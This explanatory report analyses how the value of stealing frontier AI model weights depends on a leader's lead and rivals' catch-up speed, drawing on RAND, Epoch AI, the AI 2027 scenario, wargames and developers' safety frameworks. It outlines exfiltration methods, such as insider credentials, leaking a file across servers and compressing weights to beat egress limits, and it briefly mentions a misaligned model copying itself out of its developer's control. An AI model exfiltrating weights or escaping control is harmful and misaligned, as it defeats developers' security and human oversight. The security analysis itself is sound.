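# How the value of stealing frontier AI model weights depends on the leader's lead and rivals' speed of catching up

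## What a thief of model weights gets, and what it means to be ahead

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 is essentially a very long list of these numbers and a fairly short description of how to combine them. Anyone with a copy can run the model if they have suitable hardware and software. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Its weights are among its developer's most valuable assets, and security researchers have worried for several years that a rival state or company will steal them.

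How much a rival would gain from stealing a model's weights depends on how much work the theft would save it. A rival that is years behind would save years of work, while one that will have an equally good model within months anyway has less obvious reason to steal. People who study AI security disagree about how far this reasoning goes, and much of the disagreement is about what exactly the thief gets and what it means to be ahead.

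### An expensive file that is cheap to use

Training begins with weights that are little more than random numbers. For months, the developer's software repeatedly feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve them. This takes thousands of specialised chips, which provide processing power, or compute. It also takes data. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes collections of several trillion words, much of it from the internet, along with examples that people wrote for the purpose and rankings of one AI answer against another. Training also requires skilled staff. Their methods and know-how, or algorithmic insights, include the model's architecture (its design before training starts) and the order of the training steps. An insight may fit in a single sentence, and it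 often moves between companies when a researcher changes jobs.

Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the file containing a leading model's weights at several terabytes, which makes it hard but possible to get out of a company. A few ordinary hard drives would hold it. Copying does not degrade the file, and the developer still has the original afterwards. The file's size does give the defender some help. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that many employees need to know a model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize, whereas few people need to read the full weights, and a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice.

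Model weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than training it. RAND estimated in 2024 that generating a thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words, cost less than half a US cent. At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. Prices and models have both changed since then, and a thief would need a great many chips to run a model for millions of users.

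In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs the RAND centre behind that research, says a thief doesn't need the compute, training data and algorithmic improvements that went into the training run, or the talent and infrastructure, which published training costs usually leave out. A company can monitor how customers use a model through its API, the interface that outside programs use to reach it, but cannot monitor a stolen copy running in somebody else's data centre. If the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the thief can train the refusals away. The thief still needs compute to run the model, some skill in machine learning, and the architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. Nevo calls these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights, though people disagree about whether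 that holds for a rival short of chips.

Nevo valued the saving at at least hundreds of millions of dollars, citing GPT-4's training cost of $78 million and the nearly $200 million that Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train. Spending has grown since then. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of models it released; the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic's expenses totaled about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly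 $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. These last two sums include the cost of serving customers, so they are upper limits on the cost of building models.

Stealing the weights saves a rival what it would otherwise have spent on the cheapest other way to reach the same capability. Toner speaks of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars per model, which is about right for a final training run but much too low for the research that made the run possible. *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, describes weights as the end-product of the developer's entire investment. That total can overstate the thief's gain, though, because most of the money goes on finding out what works, and as Epoch AI notes, a competitor who learns that from the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost.

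### Who would steal them

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by their resources and skill. For the value of a theft, motive matters more.

The debate centres on thieves that are themselves racing to build advanced AI, whether states or companies. Such a thief wants the capability sooner, and may also want to use the model to help build the next one. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft by such an adversary could wipe out years of technological advantage, which assumes that the leader is years ahead.

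Another kind of thief would steal the weights to sell them. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that its author describes as hastily written, guesses that a country in the race might pay $100 million or more for a frontier model, but then doubts it. If free models of nearly the same quality are a couple of months behind, the buyer is paying only for a lead of a couple of months. The thief also couldn't easily make money by offering the model to the public, because the original developer has more chips and could undercut the price. These are one writer's guesses, but the reasoning is easy to check and seems sound for models already on sale.

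Criminals and terrorists want a model without safeguards that they can use for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. They need a model past a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model first makes a particular harmful or military use possible, but it doesn't have to be the best in the world. Nevo is most concerned about this kind of theft. Banerjee adds activists who would publish the weights on principle. He also raises the possibility that a misaligned model copies itself out of the developer's control, which poses different problems from theft by a rival.

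### Lead, catch-up time and catch-up speed

"Two years ahead" can mean that the leader reached the follower's present level two years ago, or that the follower will need two more years to reach the leader's. The first is the lead, and it looks backward. The second is the catch-up time, which looks forward from today, assumes no theft, and takes the leader's present best model as the target. What connects them is catch-up speed, the follower's rate of progress relative to the rate at which the leader covered the same ground:

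catch-up time = lead ÷ catch-up speed

Suppose developer A reached some level of capability in January 2025 and developer B reaches it in January 2026, so A's lead is twelve months. If B now moves at the pace A did, it will match A's January 2026 model in January 2027. At twice that pace it will take six months, and at half that pace it will take two years.

To steal A's model, B has to get in, copy the file, and bring the model into useful operation. Suppose the total time this takes, the theft delay, is four months. The time saved is the catch-up time minus the theft delay, or zero if the delay is longer. B saves eight months if it moves at A's old pace, two months if it is twice as fast, and twenty months if it is half as fast. The time saved varies tenfold across these cases, even though the lead is twelve months in all of them.

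People who treat the lead as the time a thief would save are therefore assuming that the follower moves at exactly the leader's old pace and that stealing takes no time. The lead is easier to measure because it is in the past, but the thief's decision depends on a forecast of the time saved. Catching up here means matching A's January model, not drawing level with A, which is presumably building a better model in the meantime.

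Many followers are fast followers, developers that reproduce others' advances soon after they appear. Open-weight models and distillation can both help them without any break-in. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights for anyone to download. After that, RAND observes, there is no point in guarding any particular copy. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Toner thinks it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of its own training but cannot fully reproduce the stronger model.

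What a thief gains also depends on whether the leader has released the model. A rival can usually buy access to a released model, so stealing it adds control more than capability. The thief can modify the model and use it without a supplier monitoring them or cutting off their account. Outsiders cannot rent or distil a model that the developer uses only internally, and they may not know how good it is, so a lead measured on released models can understate the real one. Toner says that frontier companies increasingly use their own models, some of them unreleased, to automate their work. Banerjee thinks the case for theft is strongest for internal models, and imagines one that makes AI research five times faster. A thief who took that model would also get the speed-up.

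### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND does count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently onto the internet: a Meta language model in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral that came close to GPT-4's performance, in early 2024. Nobody has shown that a rival broke in to get either model.

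Thieves have taken other things from AI companies. Toner's April 2026 testimony lists an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of its methods. It also lists Linwei Ding, whom a US court convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. Weeks before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. A frontier model's weights are roughly that size, so at least one firm in the supply chain failed to stop a transfer that large. In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported more attempts to copy its models' abilities through ordinary access, but no direct attacks on frontier models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*.

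No theft of weights from a frontier developer appears to have been publicly confirmed since. The nearest case is a breach in early October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the company's investigation found the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited number of accounts. A Chinese-language account, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), says explicitly that these included unfinished model weights. Someone's weights were therefore probably exposed, but there is no sign that they came from a frontier model.

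The attackers may not have been after the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) attributes the attack to a criminal group out for money and connects it with a wider trade in which hackers hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Some victims have been charged more than $100,000 in a day. A criminal who only wants to sell the use of a good model doesn't need the weights, because a stolen password gives access to the model and the victim pays for the chips.

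The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russian foreign intelligence, the attackers put malware into more than 200 chosen organisations, including the Pentagon and Microsoft. The operation began in 2019 and, by Nevo's account, went undetected for about 14 months. A state that stole weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret. Banerjee points out that if it published the model or sold access to it, the developer could recognise the model, for instance by typing in a secret phrase it had trained the model to respond to. A state that used the model only in its own laboratories would be much less likely to be caught this way.

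Nobody can count thefts and check whether they become more common as the lead grows, so the debate about incentives relies on indirect evidence: how far behind the followers are, what they already get by other means, and what they could do with a stolen model.

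## The view that a longer lead makes theft more valuable

The further behind a rival is, the more time it saves by stealing, so a longer lead makes the leader's weights a better target. That much is hard to dispute, but a rival deciding whether to steal also has to weigh the financial cost of the operation, the chance that it fails, and the risk that the victim retaliates.

### From time saved to expected gain

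A short formula combines these considerations. It is a simplification for comparing arguments, and none of the works discussed below uses it.

expected gain = p × (v × H + S) − K

H = max(0, L/r − D)

p is the chance that the operation succeeds, H is the time saved in months, and v is the value to the rival of having the model one month earlier. S is the development spending that the rival can cancel once it has the stolen model. K is the cost of the operation, including any retaliation, which the rival bears whether or not the theft works. The second line is the time saved as defined earlier, where L is the lead, r is the catch-up speed and D is the theft delay. The "max" keeps the time saved from falling below zero.

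Suppose the lead is six months and the theft delay is three. A follower moving at the leader's old pace (r = 1) needs six months to catch up, so stealing saves it three. At one and a half times that pace it needs four months and saves one. At half the pace it needs twelve months and saves nine. If r = 1 and the lead doubles to twelve months, the time saved triples from three months to nine, because the theft delay stays at three months however long the lead is.

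Some invented figures show how this can affect the decision. Suppose that having the weights a month earlier is worth $200 million to the rival and cancels $300 million of its spending, that the operation and the retaliation cost it $500 million, and that the chance of success is one half.

| Lead | Catch-up speed | Catch-up time | Time saved | Expected gain | Chance of success needed to break even |
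|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5 | 4 months | 1 month | −$250 million | 100% |
| 6 months | 1 | 6 months | 3 months | −$50 million | 56% |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 12 months | 9 months | +$550 million | 24% |
| 12 months | 1 | 12 months | 9 months | +$550 million | 24% |

For a rival six months behind and advancing at the leader's old pace, trying to steal the weights is slightly worse than not trying. If the rival is twelve months behind, the same operation with the same odds of success is well worth attempting. A rival six months behind but advancing at half that pace would gain exactly as much from the theft as the one twelve months behind.

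The theft delay matters most when the lead is short. If the delay is three months, a rival that could catch up on its own in four months saves only one month by stealing, and one extra month of delay would eliminate that saving. The same extra month would cut the saving of a rival that needs twelve months from nine months to eight. Theft saves time only if the lead is longer than r × D, which is three months for a rival at the leader's old pace and four and a half months for the faster one. Beyond that, each extra month of lead adds 1/r months to the time saved. When the lead is several years, a three-month delay is small by comparison, so doubling the lead roughly doubles the time saved.

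Adding S can count research spending twice. For example, if a rival spends $100 million a month on research, an analyst might value a saving of six months at $600 million because six months of research costs that much. That figure already includes the spending that S is meant to cover. To avoid this, v should cover only what the rival gains from having the model sooner, such as sales, military uses or faster research, and S should cover only the bills it stops paying.

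Those bills include only money the rival has not yet spent and would otherwise have spent on its next-best route, the cheapest way of reaching the same capability without theft. A rival in a race probably cancels very little spending, since it still needs its researchers and chips to build the next model. For such a rival, S is close to zero and nearly all of the gain comes from the time saved. In the example, setting S to zero turns the six-month case at r = 1 into a loss of $200 million, while the twelve-month case still yields a gain of $400 million.

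The formula also treats v, p and K as independent of the lead, which is doubtful. A developer that is far ahead may guard its weights more closely, and its government may be more willing to retaliate. The model's value can also change while the lead stays the same. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the incentive to steal weights grows as models become more powerful and more costly to develop, which is a claim about v and S. If every developer improved at the same pace, models would become more powerful and more expensive every year without any change in the lead, and on this reasoning theft would still become more attractive. So a rise in attempted thefts wouldn't by itself show that a longer lead had caused it.

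### Unreleased models

People who worry about theft by a rival state often have unreleased models in mind. For example, The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, published the opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* in the first half of 2025. The article cites expert estimates that China was then seven to ten months behind the United States, and argues that American investment and chip export controls could preserve or widen the lead as long as the US protects its breakthroughs from theft and sabotage.

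The article is more concerned about China stealing models that companies are still testing or use only internally, including specialised ones for AI research, than about the theft of publicly available models such as ChatGPT. China could use such a model in its armed forces and hacking operations, or to help build its next generation of models. The article also describes a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers steal a large model and distil it into smaller, cheaper ones. They would benefit from billions of dollars of American research, partly avoid the chip controls, and be able to undercut American companies on price.

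A thief can save more time by stealing an unreleased model than a released one, because the lead on unreleased models can be longer. Suppose the best released American model is six months ahead of its Chinese equivalent and the best unreleased one is ten months ahead. With a theft delay of three months and r = 1, stealing the released model saves three months and stealing the unreleased one saves seven.

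The Cipher Brief only partly supports the view that longer leads encourage theft. It supports the idea that the hidden part of a lead is valuable, but it is unclear on whether the temptation to steal grows with the lead as a whole. The article predicts that internal models will become attractive targets as China closes the gap, which, taken literally, is nearly the opposite of that view. The reason may be that once a rival can match every model on public sale, only the unreleased ones are worth stealing, or that a rival close behind has the staff and equipment to use what it takes. The article is consistent with either explanation.

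The article is pessimistic about preventing theft. It cites a count by the security company CrowdStrike showing that China-related hacking activity rose by 150% in 2024, and some experts' belief that no commercial product can currently protect an internet-connected system against a determined state. This evidence about hacking in general suggests that p, the chance of success, is not negligible for a capable state, but it doesn't establish the chance of stealing a file of several terabytes from a frontier developer.

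### A theft at six months and none at two

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario, is the most detailed account of a state deciding whether to steal a model. Its five authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario mainly follows an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

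In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models, and China has around 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power. Chinese spies have been stealing algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain for years. The weights are harder to steal, and Chinese intelligence thinks it could perhaps do so only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. So China's leaders have to decide whether to steal the current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one and risk being unable to steal it.

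The formula above covers a single theft, but it can be extended to this choice. Suppose the next model would be worth twice as much to China as Agent-1, and the operation would cost the same either way. If China's chance of success falls from 60% to 40% while it waits, waiting is still better. If it falls to 20%, stealing Agent-1 is better. A rival that expects the lead to grow can therefore have a reason to delay a theft, at least if it has only one chance. Banerjee also raises the possibility of having only "one chance", but would not be surprised if attackers got many, because security is hard. A rival with many chances has much less reason to wait.

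In the scenario, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain has kept to itself and is using to triple the speed of its algorithmic research. An insider's administrator credentials give the thieves access to about 25 servers, each of which leaks roughly 4% of a three-terabyte file. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours because China has spent years getting people into the right places. Russia tries to steal the same model and fails because it started too late. The theft delay therefore depends a good deal on what the thief did before deciding to steal, and a state with spies already in position can benefit from theft at a shorter lead than a state without them.

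OpenBrain detects the transfer. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because DeepCent has already cut its main site off from outside networks. The United States and China both move forces around Taiwan. By August, DeepCent has deployed the stolen model and trained it further, and is two months behind OpenBrain.

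Following RAND's categories, *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario by one of its authors, allows up to $10 million and about 100 people for a standard operation of this kind by a leading state agency, and up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people for a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. A frontier developer spends far more than $10 million. For a state that can succeed on that budget, retaliation and the loss of later opportunities probably make up most of K. Dean also polled security professionals at workshops on whether a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. They agreed strongly enough that one would for him to conclude that current security falls far short of preventing it.

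Dean applies similar reasoning to the defender. He expected American companies to give security a low priority through 2025, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek had brought open-weight models closer to the frontier, and because the companies gained more from letting many employees work with the weights. From 2026 he expected a lead of about six months to matter more, since AI would be speeding up AI research and the advantage could compound, which would give companies a reason to secure the weights. If he is right, the same conditions would make weights both more valuable to steal and harder to steal, so the number of successful thefts could rise or fall.

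He also defines a company's security by whether it has a 95% chance of stopping a given class of attacker from stealing the weights in under two months. The time limit makes sense because a defender who can't make theft impossible may still make it too slow to be useful. If a rival is two months behind and moves at the leader's old pace, delaying theft by two months is enough, since by then the rival has an equally good model of its own. A rival twelve months behind could still skip up to ten months of work by stealing the weights after that delay.

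China doesn't steal Agent-2's successors in the scenario. One author later explained in an online discussion that this had been a toss-up, and gave two reasons from memory. The first was that OpenBrain and the American government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower. The second was that China was by then only two to three months behind, so it would have gained too little from another theft to justify the extra difficulty and time.

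The scenario's numbers mostly support this. The next model, Agent-3, is about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so copying the file would take more than three months. OpenBrain's lead is two months, so a rival moving at OpenBrain's old pace would catch up before the copy was complete. DeepCent is progressing at only half OpenBrain's present speed, but because OpenBrain has been accelerating, that is more than half the speed at which OpenBrain covered those two months. Theft would therefore save DeepCent between nothing and one month. If DeepCent were three months behind, the same reasoning would allow a saving of up to three months, so the second reason is sensitive to a one-month difference in the lead, which nobody could forecast with confidence.

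A commentator who had read the scenario before its release, but had not helped write it, replied that they now thought China would probably also have stolen the full weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4, or at least what the model had gained from the later stages of its training. Developers seem to be moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and thieves may be able to compress a model more than the scenario assumed. Both would make limits on outgoing data less of an obstacle. The commentator still thought a single theft plausible, though less likely.

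The two largely agree about the lead but differ on how long theft would take. When the lead is two months, that difference is enough to decide whether theft is worthwhile. If China could get Agent-3 in two weeks instead of three months, it would save at least a month and a half, at a time when OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month. Whether AI-driven research will make a month worth that much is a separate question.

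AI 2027 shouldn't be relied on too heavily as a forecast. It describes itself as one of many possible futures and says events in 2027 could plausibly run about five times faster or slower than depicted. Some of its estimates have also moved later since publication. The six-month lead and China's theft of the model were both choices made in writing the scenario, so it can't be evidence that the lead would cause the theft. The scenario is useful because writing it required deciding what each side would do next and explaining why a thief who had succeeded once would stop.

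### Theft that cancels a lead a state has paid for

By August 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese leaders expect their gap with the US to widen again. Some suggest trying again to steal the weights, perhaps by getting people physically into a data centre. Others want to move against Taiwan, where most of America's AI chips come from. A rival that is falling behind may turn to something worse if it can't steal the weights.

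In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this view to argue against the proposal that the United States should race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a race generally assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what a rival would then do.

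A rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have a strong reason to steal the weights. Theft could close the gap quickly and cheaply, "effectively negating some of the lead" gained through American investment. If American security were good enough to prevent this, the rival might instead attack the data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. So if espionage works, the rival keeps pace, and if it fails, the project may provoke a war. Katzke and Futerman doubt that security could be perfect, and point out that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Very strict measures would also put off talented researchers and concentrate the work in fewer places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

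On these assumptions v is enormous, because the last few months before one side gains a decisive advantage could determine whether the other survives as an independent power. Even a small chance of success would then justify an expensive operation. The rival would compare theft with a military strike as well as with catching up gradually, and theft looks less dangerous than a strike on a nuclear-armed country. A long lead makes both theft and a strike more likely. Katzke and Futerman accept that a rival might not attack if it thought it could win the race, though they consider such a close race dangerous for other reasons.

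The argument depends on the assumption about decisive advantage, which they adopt from their opponents and do not defend. They acknowledge that if AI improved military power gradually, other states could keep rough parity through their own projects, and a lead of several months would then be no emergency. The word "some" in their claim about the lead also matters, because the leader will normally be working on a better model than the one it lost.

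An anonymous forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, considers the leader's side. Better security makes winning a race more valuable and losing it worse, because the losers are less able to steal the winner's weights, so it might encourage states to race. The post offers this only as one plausible effect and does not claim that it is likely. A lead therefore has one value to the leader who holds it and another to a rival who might steal it, and good security raises the first while lowering the expected gain from theft.

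### Theft in simulation games

Games provide some evidence about how people behave when they are losing an AI race. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually split into four teams, two governments and two technology companies, and compete to develop an AI system as transformative as the steam engine or farming. Each turn, a team divides up its research effort and takes up to two policy actions, some of which it can keep secret. The facilitator decides the results, partly by rolling dice.

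Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across all the games. It used up one of a team's two actions, so players evidently thought it worthwhile. Early on, teams mostly used their hacking ability to take intellectual property or sabotage research, but late in the game hacking often became decisive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in hacking. The bloc that was behind in research could then catch up on the last turn by stealing. The victims were often surprised to discover that several turns of successful research might have been for nothing because they hadn't secured it.

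In quite a few games, the runner-up went further and attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. This fits the dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe but doesn't independently support it, since they cite the same games as evidence.

The frequency of theft in the game is weak evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the paper about it, as they acknowledge, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. The players tended to be young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and many already worked on AI or were training to. The rules give every team a stock of "cyber power" and make accumulating it one of the ways to win, so players would be expected to use it. The game also doesn't separate weights from other research secrets. This is a serious drawback for judging the value of weights, because other secrets can help a rival that has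 a good research programme even without a copy of the model.

The facilitators also mention that the game has trouble representing companies that publish their models, such as Meta and Mistral. A team that is behind therefore lacks a realistic version of one of the main alternatives to theft, which is to download a fairly good model for free. That option probably makes stealing a better model less urgent for real competitors that are behind than it seems to a player with two turns left.

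Scenarios and games can reveal moves that a formula with fixed numbers leaves out, such as waiting for a better model, retaliating, or starting a war because theft has failed. They can't measure how strongly the lead affects the decision to steal, because the designers set the odds of success and the penalty for being caught. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also do not break theft down by the size of the lead, so their games show that players who are behind often steal, but not that theft increases as they fall further behind. A better test would run the same game many times with different starting leads, and with open-weight models available, and count the thefts.

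## The view that fast catch-up makes theft less worthwhile

Real companies and governments that fall behind can download a good model for free, unlike players in the Intelligence Rising games. People who doubt that weights are worth stealing begin their argument with this fact. A thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and what it could have had anyway by waiting or paying, so a good free alternative removes most of the benefit.

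If this is right, how far the thief's own laboratories trail the frontier matters less. Suppose a country is two years behind, but the best open-weight models trail by only two months and improve as fast as the leader did. In two months, the country can download a model as good as today's best. If stealing the weights takes three months, the theft saves no time and still risks retaliation.

But the country would be relying on other companies to keep publishing their models, and companies change their policies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives examples in both directions. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but the company has since backed away from that strategy. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu, in contrast, began publishing models, citing DeepSeek's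 example. A rival that expects companies to stop publishing free models has more reason to steal than today's gap suggests.

### Selling stolen weights

Banerjee doubts the resale value of stolen weights, partly because open-weight models are close behind and partly because the developer can undercut anyone who sells access to its model. If thieves sold access to a model that hadn't been released yet, he expects the developer would respond by releasing it and win on price, although he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy would slow it down.

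He also points out that weights reveal little beyond a model's architecture about how the developer built it, so the buyer wouldn't learn how to build the next one. Banerjee allows that a model might have absorbed its developer's secrets, for example by training on internal documents, and the buyer could then ask it for them. A commenter on the post doubted that current models were trained on such material. In any case, Banerjee thinks a thief who can get the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too.

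The buyers he has in mind are countries in the AI race, and being undercut matters little to them. A government that wants a model for its intelligence services or its own laboratories doesn't need to make a profit on it. A buyer that learns little about the developer's methods still gets a working model. So the low resale price depends mostly on how close the open-weight models are to the frontier, and a thief could charge much more if those models fell a year behind.

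These doubts apply least to unreleased models that speed up AI research, which Banerjee considers the best targets. He is less sure that an unreleased model without that ability is worth stealing.

### Why followers can move faster than leaders

A leader has to find out which ideas work, and many don't, while a follower at least knows that the goal is reachable. Runners had tried for years to run a mile in under four minutes before Roger Bannister did it in 1954, and a second runner did it within two months. Epoch AI uses the phrase "four minute mile" for the same effect in AI, where laboratories see from another's breakthrough that it is possible and put their effort into repeating it.

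Methods also spread when researchers gossip or move from a leading company to a smaller one, as some have from OpenAI to the French company Mistral. Other researchers reconstruct methods from papers and published models.

One example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. They knew the general architecture, but not its details or the training methods. DeepMind didn't publish those until July 15, 2021, the day the academics' paper came out. Epoch AI estimates that their system, RoseTTAFold, took about half as much computation to train as AlphaFold 2.

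RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 but was less accurate. On a standard measure of how well predicted protein shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, so RoseTTAFold was roughly twice as far from a perfect score. A biologist who needed the extra accuracy would still have wanted AlphaFold 2.

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, works through a problem at length before answering. Several other laboratories also had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the computation that went into o1, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

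But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the followers were further behind than the public dates suggest. They also couldn't start copying an advance they hadn't heard of, which is another reason to treat unreleased models separately.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the computing power, even though AlphaFold 2 and o1 were imitated successfully. Many Chinese and open-weight developers were in roughly that position in early 2026. Even a developer that understood a new model completely on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them from having to find out what works. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value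 rose by a modest 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology increased their research by 10%.

Epoch AI asks whether a follower can compete at the frontier, which is harder than matching a model the leader has already built. A follower could always stay three months behind, never winning the race, and still have little reason to steal. Of these limits, training time is the most relevant to the value of theft. If a training run takes three months and stealing takes one, theft saves two months even for a follower that already knows every method.

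### How much cheaper it is to go second

Economists have measured the advantage of going second in other industries. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied how much money and time firms needed to copy one another's new products legally. Their data covered 48 products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, according to Mansfield's *R&D and Innovation* (1984). The cost of imitation included everything from applied research to building a plant and starting to market the product. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale.

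On average, imitators spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. If the same were true of AI, a follower would move about 1.4 times as fast as the leader had. With a lead of twelve months and a theft delay of three months, stealing would then save the follower 5.4 months, compared with nine months if it moved at the leader's original pace. With a lead of six months, the saving would fall from three months to 1.2. The follower's faster pace therefore reduces the time saved by 40% when the lead is twelve months and by 60% when it is six.

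The average imitator still had to do about two-thirds of the work, so the study doesn't show that imitation is easy. Imitators copied about 60% of patented innovations within four years, which Mansfield considered surprisingly quick. But four years would be far too slow for a company trying to keep up in AI, and the other 40% went even longer without being copied.

The averages may not carry over to AI. Products varied considerably around them, and Mansfield attributes much of this variation to the share of the innovator's cost that went on research, whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented. An AI developer spends most of its research computing on experiments, some of which a follower can skip, so copying could be cheaper than in Mansfield's industries. But a follower that can't get enough chips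 may be unable to copy a model at any reasonable price. The study supports the general claim that going second is cheaper and quicker, but judging whether it is quick enough to make theft pointless requires evidence from AI.

### Security rules that depend on other developers

Developers also have less reason to guard their weights when others give away comparable models. This was partly why Dean expected American companies to give security a low priority through 2025. He also expected the leading Chinese companies to invest little in security before 2026, since DeepSeek was following others quickly and publishing the results.

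Some developers have written a version of this reasoning into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a model needs once it reaches a dangerous capability threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may lower its own requirements for a type of capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. The framework elsewhere counts security controls as safeguards, so the clause seems to cover the protection of weights.

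OpenAI may not keep the clause. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels for the weights of models that reach its thresholds, but the company can accept a lower level as adequate. It can do so, for example, if the protection matches or exceeds what other developers give to models with similar capabilities or risks, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The framework also says that some precautions have much less value to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

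Google DeepMind's comparison could set a very low standard. An open-weight model has no protection against copying, so if one had similar capabilities, almost any security would match it. Even among closed models, each developer could justify weak security by pointing to the others. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must stay stronger than the other developer's is meant to prevent developers from lowering their standards in this way, but safeguards only slightly stronger than none would provide little protection.

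The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also publishes regular risk reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version of the policy by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, these reports assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the part that Anthropic's own models add. Publishing both lets Anthropic say that the industry as a whole is creating too much risk even when its own contribution is small.

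The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses are mainly meant to prevent serious harm to the public, so they are only indirect evidence of what a rival would gain. They also compare a model with what other developers have already built or released. A model that nobody else can match today therefore gets no exemption, even if a competitor will probably match it in two months, which may be too soon for a thief to benefit.

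### Uneven gaps and cheap theft

A small average gap can hide a large one in the ability that a thief wants. A follower might be two months behind in nine abilities and twelve months behind in a tenth, which makes its average gap three months. If it moves at the leader's old pace and theft takes three months, stealing would appear to save no time based on the average, but it would save nine months for the tenth ability.

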